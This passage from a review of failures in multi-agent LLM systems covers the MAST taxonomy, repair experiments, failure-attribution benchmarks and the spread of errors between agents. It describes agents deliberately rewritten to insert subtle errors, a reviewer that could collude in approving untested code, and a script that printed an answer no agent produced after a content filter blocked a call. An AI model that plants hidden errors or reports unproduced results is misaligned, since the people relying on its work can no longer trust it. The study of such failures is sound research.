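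*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared the symptoms of failures with their causes. The study recorded the phase and the part of the system where the error entered each run, and labeled the symptoms with MAST modes, 2.9 per run on average. Each frequent mode had between 4 and 11 different points of origin. One origin, an agent reasoning wrongly about the state of its task, was among the three most common for all ten modes examined. A developer who learns that a system suffers from step repetition therefore knows what to look for in the traces, but doesn't yet know what to change.

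### Where the 1,642 traces come from

ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 supply 1,357 of the 1,642 traces, about 83%. Four other systems supply the remaining 285, and CAMEL supplies none. ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote small programs, and AG2 mostly solved mathematics problems. The overall shares therefore mainly describe how three libraries fail at two kinds of work. The group's own comparisons between libraries, models and benchmarks suggest that a different mix would change those shares.

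CAMEL's absence is unfortunate, because its four recurring faults fit fairly clearly into the list. Role flipping would come under 1.2, repeated instructions under 1.3 and endless goodbyes under 1.5, while promising to act and then not acting resembles 2.6. The group did see agents leave their roles in ChatDev, where the chief product officer sometimes settled the product vision without the chief executive, but disobeying a role (1.2) accounts for only 1.5% of labels. Role flipping may be a minor problem outside CAMEL, or CAMEL's two-character conversations may provoke it, but distinguishing between these explanations would require data from CAMEL.

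### Repairing ChatDev and AG2

A classification of failures should help people fix them. The group tested this on two libraries by changing the prompts or the workflow while keeping the models and the users' requests the same.

The researchers wrote 32 programming tasks for ChatDev, from a body-mass-index calculator to a two-player chess game in the terminal. The revised prompts allowed only the senior agent in a conversation to end it, which gave the chief executive the last word. They also included instructions for the verifying agents to look for edge cases specific to the task, so the resulting gain cannot be credited to the chief executive's authority alone. A separate repair changed ChatDev's workflow, which normally moves from phase to phase without going back. In the new version, work could return for another round, and the process ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed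 that the programmer had addressed all the review comments, or when it reached a cap on rounds.

The group tested AG2 with MathChat, in which a student agent and an assistant that can run Python solve problems together. The 200 problems came from GSM-Plus, which contains school mathematics questions altered to make models err. The improved prompt had a clearer structure and a section on checking the answer. The new workflow had three agents: a solver that reasoned without tools, a coder that wrote and ran Python, and a verifier that reviewed the discussion and was the only one allowed to end it. The group ran each version six times.

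| System and tasks | Original | Better prompts | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% (8 tasks) | 34.4% (11 tasks) | 40.6% (13 tasks) |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, GSM-Plus | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, GSM-Plus | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The AG2 results are the more solid of the two. With better prompts, AG2 solved about 10 more of the 200 problems with either model, cutting errors by roughly a third. With GPT-4o, a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired results without assuming a particular distribution, gave a p-value of 0.03 for both repairs. If this was the usual two-sided test on six pairs, 0.03 is the lowest possible value and means that the repaired version did better in every pair. With GPT-4, the new workflow made no clear difference (p = 0.4). The repetitions measure only the variation between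 runs, so they do not show how the repairs would do on other problems.

ChatDev's gains look larger but are less certain, amounting to three and five extra programs. Even in the most favourable case, where the new workflow kept all eight original successes and added five, a sign test, which measures how often chance alone would push every changed task in the same direction, would give p = 0.06. The baseline also varies. Unmodified ChatDev has a success rate of 25.0% in the repair experiment but 33.3% in the April version's overview of failure rates, a gap nearly as large as the gain from better prompts. MetaGPT's success rate on tasks with the same name fell from 66% in the March version to 40% in April. Differences in task selection or grading could explain these shifts, but they are a reason not to rely on a difference of three programs.

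No single type of repair was best in both systems. The new workflow did better than the new prompts in ChatDev, but the prompts did at least as well in AG2. On HumanEval, whose short problems ChatDev already solved nine times out of ten, neither repair made much difference.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) reported a larger improvement in a later tutorial, where they used the judge's feedback to redesign a small system built with LangChain, another open library. They replaced a redundant agent with one that had been missing and gave the agents memory between steps. With the same model, performance rose by 53% over the initial design. The gain may be smaller in a mature system, since a demonstration system with a redundant agent has a lot of room for improvement.

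### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, partly because the repairs raised success without changing the model. They also cite research on high-reliability organisations, human institutions that do dangerous work but rarely have accidents. Several MAST failure modes break rules that these organisations follow. For instance, an agent that oversteps its role violates a strict hierarchy, and one that fails to ask for clarification ignores the expertise of others.

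The repairs show that design matters, at least in AG2, but they don't rule out that a better model would also have fixed the failures. For example, the improved AG2 prompt includes an instruction to verify the answer. A stronger model might verify it without the instruction, in which case the prompt would add little. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in the AutoGen experiments, where a separate safety checker helped GPT-3.5 Turbo much more than GPT-4.

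The failures that remained after the repairs are just as hard to interpret. With the new workflow, ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 tasks. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the system needs deeper redesign, but a model too weak for the tasks would produce the same result. Their best example is a version of Wordle, the word-guessing game, with a new word each day. ChatDev wrote one with a small fixed list of words. When they added an explicit instruction not to use a fixed list, ChatDev used one anyway and introduced new errors. They blame the way the system interprets specifications, but GPT-4o might also have ignored the instruction without the rest of the system. Only a run with the model alone could tell the two explanations apart.

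The way the libraries pass on information supports the conjecture more strongly. ChatDev hands only the solutions from one phase to the next, so its programmer can miss a rule however capable the model is. A better model could reduce the damage by writing fuller solutions or asking more questions, but it would be working around a design fault. Loss of conversation history is a similar problem when the program has cut the record.

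The conjecture as worded is also modest. The group says that better models will not be enough to deal with the full list, which would be true if even one failure mode remained. It would be more useful to know how many of the failures a better model removes. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o gives little evidence on this, because they started at nearly the same level on the AG2 problems.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to agents that handle IT incidents, for example by querying logs and taking actions on a company's servers. Writing about the same work, Cemri, Pan and Stoica report 2.6 failure modes per trace for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Both models date from 2025. Gemini's runs typically failed at one bottleneck, while in the GPT-OSS runs a small mismatch in reasoning set off a series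 of further faults. Changing the model can evidently halve the number of failure modes recorded per trace without bringing it to zero. This is consistent with the conjecture as worded, but it gives the model a larger role in failures than the repair experiments suggest.

### Labels on runs that succeed

The judge also finds failure modes in successful runs, because agents can repeat a step and still finish the program, or skip a check on code that happens to be correct. *MASIF* (2026) studies how agents absorb such errors or pass them on, in both successful and failed traces.

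If a mode occurs as often in successful runs as in failed ones, its frequency doesn't explain why runs fail. For example, if 60% of failed runs and 60% of successful runs contain a repeated step, those figures are not evidence that repetition causes failure. Some later users of MAST cannot make this comparison. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, labels only failed runs. It sensibly treats the labels as descriptions of the failures that remain, not as their causes.

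Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, and concluded that some failure modes are fatal while others are compatible with success. Their percentages imply 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT. With so few runs, the verdict on some modes depends on one or two cases. A mode that occurred in just two ChatDev runs would have a 44% chance of appearing only in failed runs even if it had no relation to the outcome (20/30 × 19/29). It would have to occur in seven runs, all of them failures, before the probability of such a result by chance fell below 5%. With 14 modes, a few are likely to seem fatal by chance.

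It is also uncertain whether the labeled breakdowns cause runs to fail. A hard task makes failure more likely and also makes the agents work longer, which gives them more chances to repeat steps or lose track of what they are doing. Failed runs would then have more labels even if the labeled breakdowns caused none of the failures.

The follow-up on IT incidents keeps the distinction between fatal and benign modes. Its fatal modes include agents that do not stop at the right point and agents whose actions depart from their reasoning. The group's answer to the problem of labels on successful runs is, in effect, that developers should prioritize the modes that separate failures from successes, whatever their overall frequency. This is good advice, but following it requires many more runs per system than the 30 from ChatDev or MetaGPT.

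### What the list leaves out

Cemri and colleagues do not claim to have found every kind of failure, and some faults lie outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 25 runs of Magentic-One in which the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator. The experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. MAST has no label for this because all its modes describe what agents do. A judge that reads such a trace will probably attribute the failure to an agent.

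The list also depends on assumptions about how agents work together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that act for different parties and keep their records private. According to that study, loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition presuppose a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Step repetition is a surprising inclusion, since an agent can surely repeat itself in private. Such teams also have problems that MAST does not list, such as an agent having an ability that the others never discover. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several modes in the second category can occur only if agents send each other messages. A system whose agents rarely talk will therefore look well coordinated when these failures are counted, even if the agents should have talked more.

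MAST deliberately covers only correctness and leaves cost, robustness and security for later work, which is its most important omission for the study of multi-agent failures. It therefore has no failure mode for a leak of the user's files. It also has no separate mode for collusion, so a reviewer who approves untested code would be labeled 3.2 whether colluding or careless.

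## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

Failure attribution is the attempt to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the trace of a failed run. A label such as "incorrect verification" does not identify which agent made the mistake that the check should have caught, or where in the trace it happened.

### The earliest correction that would have saved the run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. It is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let τ be the failed trace, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that follows if someone replaces step t with a correct action and the agents carry on from there. If Ω is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the decisive step is

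t* = min { t : step t is a mistake and Ω(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

and the responsible agent is whichever one acted at t*.

Suppose a user asks what museum tickets cost for ten adults and two children. The museum's website lists €18 for adults, €15 for students and €8 for children. The run has five turns:

1. The orchestrator asks the web agent for the adult and child prices.
2. The web agent opens the page and reports €15 for adults and €8 for children.
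3. The calculator agent works out 10 × 15 + 2 × 8 = €166.
4. The checker repeats the arithmetic and approves it.
5. The orchestrator tells the user that the tickets cost €166.

The right answer is €196. Turn 1 contains no mistake, and turn 3 is correct arithmetic on a wrong price. Correcting turn 2 would have led the calculator to €196. The run would also have succeeded if the checker had opened the page in turn 4, or if the orchestrator had somehow written €196 in turn 5. Turn 2 is the earliest turn whose correction would have made the run succeed, so the web agent is responsible, although a MAST judge might well label the failure as poor checking.

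The definition does not work when no single correction is enough. If the calculator had also forgotten the children, correcting the adult price would still have left the total wrong. For such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most, which requires a measure of how badly a run failed. Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates out failures caused by the task itself, such as an ambiguous specification or a test that passes and fails at random.

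### Who&When in 2025 and in 2026

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses, from 184 failed runs. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of them come from CaptainAgent, a part of AG2 that assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, which Microsoft built on its own version of AutoGen. The tasks are general questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. Both systems ran on GPT-4o (*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, 2026), so the failures are those of a 2024 model. Three experts labelled the agent and step that caused the failure in each trace and settled doubtful cases by discussion.

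The group tried three ways of using a language model to find the fault. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log in one call and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one turn at a time and stops at the first turn it considers decisive, which takes up to 64 calls for a log of 64 steps. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left, which takes six calls for the same log.

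With GPT-4o, the all-at-once method scored highest at naming the agent (53.5%), and the step-by-step method scored highest at naming the step (14.2%). Naming the agent is easier because an agent usually speaks many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong turn and still blame the right agent. Wang and colleagues reported that step accuracy on Who&When fell from about 15% for traces of 10 steps to close to zero for traces approaching 100.

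*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the three methods again on the same 184 traces, using recent models, and added its own method. The table gives the results with the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

| Method | Model | Agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores in 2025 | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% | – | – |
| All at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
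| Step by step | GLM-5.2 | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | GLM-5.2 | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

With DeFA, the other two models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, found the exact step in 48.9% and 50.0% of traces. When given the whole log at once, all three models found it in only 15% to 18% of traces, about the same as GPT-4o's best method in 2025. Newer models therefore explain only part of the progress.

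With the all-at-once method, GLM-5.2 named the exact step in 17.9% of traces and an adjacent step in another 28.8%. If the model had misidentified the failure, its answers would not be adjacent to the correct step so often, so part of the problem may be that it miscounts steps in a long log. When answers within three steps count as correct, the all-at-once method nearly matches DeFA, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it is ahead, by 72.8% to 69.0%. DeFA's main advantage is precision, which a program needs if it has to resume a run from a particular step, but a person reading the trace may not.

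### Following a mistake through the trace

A log lists turns in chronological order, but the turn before a mistake is often unrelated to it. Many of the 2026 methods therefore first convert the log into a graph, with steps as nodes and an edge wherever one step used another's output.

DeFA builds this graph from two kinds of link. Some follow from the system's conventions, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A language model finds the others by reading the content, for example where a calculation uses a price from an earlier message. The model then marks every step that may have broken a requirement of the task, and traces where each of these steps got its information and whether later steps adopted or corrected the result. It compares the candidates and picks the one whose correction would most plausibly have prevented the failure. For long logs, it reads one segment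 in full alongside summaries of the rest.

In one Who&When trace, agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A web agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the system answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The retrieved table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant left it out and counted the film in eleventh place instead. Because the table at step 12 was right, DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human experts had.

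Wang and colleagues' method, DCFA, is stricter, linking an earlier step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then tests candidate steps by writing corrected versions of them and having a model predict how the run would have ended. Across six models, DCFA raised step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. However, it does not rerun the agents to check these predictions, and it needs the correct answer to the task, which developers often lack.

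A graph seems to help most with mistakes that occur late in a run. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 found 10.8% of the mistakes at step 5 or later using the raw log and 40.5% using a graph. The language model may not be essential, since *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) instead trains a small neural network on a graph that links each turn to neighbouring turns and to the same agent's other turns. Other methods use a graph of which agents can message which. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) gives this graph to the judge as a clue to the type of failure.

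### When experts blame different steps

All these scores depend on the benchmark's labels being right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. In the museum example, such a log would show that the web agent reported €15 but not the page it had opened, so nobody could tell whether the agent misread the page or the website was outdated. They estimate that a developer could not reliably assign blame in at least 21% of the 184 cases.

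The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs, with the inputs included, from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent (a single agent that repairs software). A judge that could search the trace identified the step that caused the failure in 17% of cases when given only the outputs, and in 30% when given the full record. Letting the judge rerun parts of the trace raised this to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were among the better judges, so these figures predate the strongest current models.

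Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently. They look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, and they treat a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching it. If the museum checker's instructions included comparing the prices with the website, the decisive step would be turn 4 and the checker would be responsible. If its job was only to check the arithmetic, the blame would stay with turn 2. A developer could use either the failed check, which this rule identifies, or the origin of the error, which Zhang and colleagues' rule identifies, but a judge that gives one answer will score zero on a benchmark that expects the other. "Inevitable" is also a strong word for systems with random outputs, because the orchestrator could still happen to look at the page again.

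*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows a failure to have several contributing steps instead of a single correct answer. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them and compares this with a ranking from repeated runs of a model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random ranking.

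In and colleagues go too far in concluding that the poor results on Who&When came from its single labels and not from any weakness in the models. Their experts marked as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may only mean that some experts were stricter than others, and it doesn't show that they would have disagreed about the decisive step. A score of 0.44 is also consistent with considerable weakness in the models. And DeFA matched more than half of the labels in Who&When, which would be unlikely if they were largely arbitrary.

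Experts agree more often when they have to choose one step under shared instructions. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators identified the earliest step that a developer could act on in each of 536 failed runs. All three chose the same node (a recorded event in the trace) in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. Their kappa was 0.62 for the main category of failure, which had four options adapted from MAST. The runs themselves may partly explain the agreement on the node, because in 71% of them only two or three nodes came before the chosen one.

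Strong models also disagree about what caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to locate the root cause of 1,496 failures, and all three agreed on 766, about half.

### Mistakes planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run up to some point, injects a mistake and lets the agents continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. Scores are much higher on these runs. On 300 of them, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of cases with GLM-5.2, and even the all-at-once method found it in 69.7%.

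However, a planted mistake can be recognisable from superficial cues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a word-counting classifier that reads one step at a time, so it cannot compare a step with earlier ones. Using only the agents' recorded reasoning, it found the faulty step in 100% of the runs from one system in the benchmark and 95.2% from another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% on the first system, where the agent's recorded reasoning also nearly always stopped right after the planted mistake. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

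The AFTraj benchmark contains both planted mistakes and mistakes that agents made on their own. A word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted mistakes but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. Models not trained on the labels seem to depend much less on cues in the wording, so these cues probably don't account for all of DeFA's 80.3%. Still, Who&When's natural failures are a better guide to how attribution would work in practice.

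### Repairing a step or running the task again

A developer can test whether a step caused a failure by changing it and seeing whether the run then succeeds. *DoVer* (2025) automates this test by turning each guess about the fault into an edit, resuming the run from the edited step, and comparing the outcome with the original. However, a failed run may also succeed on a second attempt without any repair, because the agents' outputs vary.

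Luan and colleagues measured how much a targeted repair adds to that. They ran 200 web tasks on AG2, CrewAI (another open library) and Magentic-One, all with the model deepseek-v4-flash, and kept the 536 runs that failed. Their software records every response from a model or tool, so it can replay a run exactly up to a chosen node, insert an instruction and let the agents continue live. For the targeted repair, fixed rules and a language model check each node for symptoms, such as a broken constraint or a repeated action. If a node looks suspicious enough, the software inserts an instruction suited to the symptom there.

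| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious node, with a suited instruction | 1 | 20.15% |
| Random node | 1 | 3.73% |
| Last node | 1 | 1.31% |
| Full rerun without guidance | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic agent | up to 3 | 3.73% |

One targeted repair fixed nearly three times as many failures as three fresh runs and did best on all three systems, though about 80% of the failures remained. The repairs at random nodes came without an instruction, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the chosen node from that of the instruction. The critic's poor result suggests that advice alone is not enough, but the critic saw only the final answer. The method acts on a visible symptom and does not look for the decisive step as Zhang and colleagues define it. Luan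 and colleagues say this can work without identifying a unique root cause.

The reruns also show that one outcome proves little. The group repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. An answer can also be accepted while the original fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the agents never extracted the weather records. In a full rerun, they answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted as correct, although they acknowledged that the figure was based on general historical patterns.

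*DAAF* (2026) searches for the editable part of the system that is at fault, rather than the step, so that developers can prevent future failures and not just rescue one run. On unseen customer-service-style tasks labelled Telecom, its repairs recovered 62.65% of failures and broke 3.23% of the tasks that had worked. When Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a program that rewrites an agent's instructions, accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same program ran without them.

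## How ordinary errors spread through a group

One agent's mistake becomes the group's mistake only if other agents accept it. In the museum example, the calculator and the checker both relied on the web agent's wrong price without opening the website. Researchers have measured how often honest agents pass on such mistakes and whether discussion corrects more mistakes than it creates.

### From one message to an agreement

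An agent that receives a message usually cannot see how the sender arrived at it. The message enters the agent's context alongside the task and the tool results, and the agent may build on its claims as if they were facts. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* describes a reviewing agent that found a bug in a piece of code but approved the same faulty line when it carried the comment "Corrected the bug". The researchers saw this in all six systems they tested.

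Once a second agent repeats a claim, a third agent reads it twice. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with the kind of model that epidemiologists use for infections. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a false claim in round t. Let β be the chance that one message containing the claim wins over a reader, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. Then

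sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. To estimate β and δ, the group gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded how it spread. When all five agents read each other's messages, β came out at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. An agent that sees the codeword from one colleague then has a 37% chance of repeating it in the next round. With two colleagues the chance is 60%, and with four it is 84%.

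The model treats every message as a separate chance to persuade, even when one agent only copied another. This reasonably describes agents that cannot tell a copy from an independent confirmation. But repeating a codeword is much easier than believing a false claim, so the fitted numbers probably overstate how fast real errors spread.

Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from the equation. A rare claim grows at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the matrix that records who reads whom. For five agents that all read each other, ρ(A) is 4, so βρ(A) is 1.48, far above the δ of 0.025. The test fails for a chain, where messages only travel forwards. There ρ(A) is zero and the formula predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. A claim can spread through a chain without amplification because each agent only has to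 pass it to the next.

The group then tested something closer to an ordinary error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the starting instructions of one agent in each of six libraries, including MetaGPT, AutoGen and CAMEL. In five of the libraries, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. These teams had only three or four agents, and models tend to give more weight to their starting instructions than to messages from other agents. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it reached the final output in fewer than 12% of runs in every setting except MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the figure was 46.7%. An undisguised mistake therefore seems to spread much less reliably than the first experiment suggests.

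How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In CrewAI and LangGraph (a library for building agent workflows), a manager agent hands out work to worker agents and collects the results. An error that began with the manager reached every agent in both, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9% of the agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

Xie and colleagues also claim that errors become harder to correct as agents build on them, an effect they call consensus inertia. As evidence, they report that the number of rounds containing the error rose from 1.0 to 3.9 when they moved the correction from step 2 to step 6. But a later correction would raise that number even if the agents accepted it at once. Studies of debate provide better evidence that groups ignore corrections.

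### Faulty agents in three structures

The faulty-agent experiments, published in 2025, tested whether some team structures withstand errors better than others. The researchers used two methods to make one agent faulty. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite the agent's prompt so that the agent still does its job but adds subtle errors. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages before they reach the others, by default altering a fifth of the lines in each message. The researchers did not tell the other agents that one was faulty.

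The six systems used three structures. In the linear systems, MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, each agent passes its work to the next. In the flat systems, CAMEL and SPP, agents talk as equals. The hierarchical systems were MAD, in which a judge hears two debaters, and AgentVerse, which recruits agents for each task. The tasks were the HumanEval programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 judgements about which of two answers was better. The table shows how many points out of 100 each structure lost on average across the tasks.

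| Model and source of errors | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rewritten prompt | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, corrupted messages | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten prompt | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, corrupted messages | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| **Average** | **23.7** | **10.5** | **5.5** |

Both models are long out of date, so these figures are more of historical interest than a forecast for current systems. With rewritten prompts, the linear systems lost more than twice as much on GPT-4o as on GPT-3.5, because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make subtle errors. Using a stronger model therefore makes the faulty agent better at introducing errors, as well as making the other agents more capable.

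The researchers credit the hierarchy, in which a higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer. Having several versions may matter more than the rank of the agent that reads them. Without the second debater in MAD, the judge would see only the faulty agent's answer. In MetaGPT, the faulty agent was the only engineer, so there was no other version. The scores for individual systems fit this reading. On code with GPT-3.5 and corrupted messages, MAD lost 8.5 points, while AgentVerse, which is also hierarchical, lost 23.2, the same as MetaGPT.

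A closer comparison used four GPT-3.5 agents on the arithmetic questions. In a team with one leader and three workers, accuracy fell from 36% to 30% with a rewritten prompt and to 28% with corrupted messages. In a team where all four exchanged answers, it fell from 28% to 20% with the rewritten prompt and to 16% with corrupted messages. On the 50 questions, the team with a leader therefore lost one fewer correct answer than the other team with the rewritten prompt and two fewer with corrupted messages. On Llama-3.1-70B, the hierarchical systems again lost least, but with corrupted messages the flat systems lost more than the linear ones (40.2 points versus 35.1).

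Errors near the top did more damage here too. On the programming problems, MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The kind of error mattered more than its position. For Self-collaboration, which runs its code, syntax errors barely changed the score (76.2 to 75.6), while logic errors cut it to 40.9. The Tic-Tac-Toe bug was also a logic error.

Sometimes an added error helped. In one CAMEL run, the code already contained a mistake, and AutoInject put a more obvious one right below it. The other agent noticed the new error and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both.

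The researchers also tried two repairs. The Challenger adds a line to every agent's prompt that lets the agent question what it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects all messages. A rewritten prompt had lowered Self-collaboration's score on the programming problems from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two repairs together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This was the best result in the study, and it comes from one system on one task with GPT-3.5.

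Detecting an error does little good if the message is still sent. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into single claims, checks them, and returns the false ones to the sender. In its strictest setting, the layer kept a planted claim out of the final output in 94% of runs. In a separate test where the layer could not block messages, it kept the claim out in 3.1% of runs, about the same as with no defence.

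### What separates failed debates from successful ones

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how honest groups of agents go wrong by themselves, which experiments with planted errors cannot show. The researchers ran 7,300 debates on questions from finance, medicine, ethics, programming and other fields. In most debates, three to seven agents first answered alone, then read each other's answers and reasons and revised their own, for up to five rounds. Of the 3,543 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round, and the researchers built their taxonomy of failures from these. The taxonomy concentrates on what agents do with each other's answers, whereas MAST covers many kinds of breakdown.

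A language model assigned most of the labels, which agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200 debates. Recovery failures, in which the group does not repair an error or loses a better answer it already had, occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates. Consensus failures occurred in 83.4%. The most common consensus failure was premature consensus, in which agents agree without checking whether the answer is right.

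The 94.9% figure is less striking than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from an error. Pitre and colleagues therefore also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares these with failed debates on the same six question sets, which exclude programming.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
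|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Persistent wrong framing (a recovery error) | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus (a consensus error) | 20% | 71% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, so the outcome seems to have depended on what happened after the error. The largest contrast was in persistent wrong framing, where agents keep a mistaken view of the question after someone has offered a better one. It was 7.5 times as common in failures, but this figure needs some caution because agents in a debate that ends correctly have usually abandoned the mistaken view. The model that labelled the failures was also told that they were failures, while the prompt for labelling successes hid the outcome. Premature consensus is a fairer comparison,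 since a group can agree too early and still be right.

New errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. In 16.5% of debates with a premature consensus, agents later ignored a correction, 1.6 times the rate in comparable debates without such a consensus. Pitre and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. The agents' stated confidence was a poor warning sign, because it rose by 10.5 points over debates that ended in a wrong answer and by only 5.5 over those that ended in a correct one.

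To find out what reduces failures, the researchers compared set-ups that differed in one respect, using the same questions for each. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Neither going from three agents to seven nor assigning explicit roles had a significant effect on the overall failure rate. Adding a supervisor made groups switch between answers less often but did not reduce failures. Larger groups were also more likely to reject a correct minority answer, which happened in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven.

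This looks inconsistent with the faulty-agent experiments, where hierarchy helped. The difference may be that only one agent was made faulty in those experiments, so the others could notice its errors. If all the agents lack the same fact, a supervisor running on a similar model lacks it too, and only new evidence helps.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their belief in a claim after reading a peer's opinion, and used the results to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. The network of who could talk to whom explained almost none of the outcome. If each exchange raises the average belief by a small amount b, then after T exchanges the average rises from its starting value m(0) to m(0) + Tb, up to a maximum of 1, whatever the network. Populations built from four of the eight models ended up confident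 in false claims. These are simulations of small models exchanging bare opinions, so they are weak evidence about agents that can look things up.

In Pitre and colleagues' debates, all the agents ran on open-weight models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and exchanged answers to set questions. The researchers say their data do not cover software teams or agents that work through shared files. The results therefore do not directly describe MetaGPT or ChatDev.

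### When discussion helps

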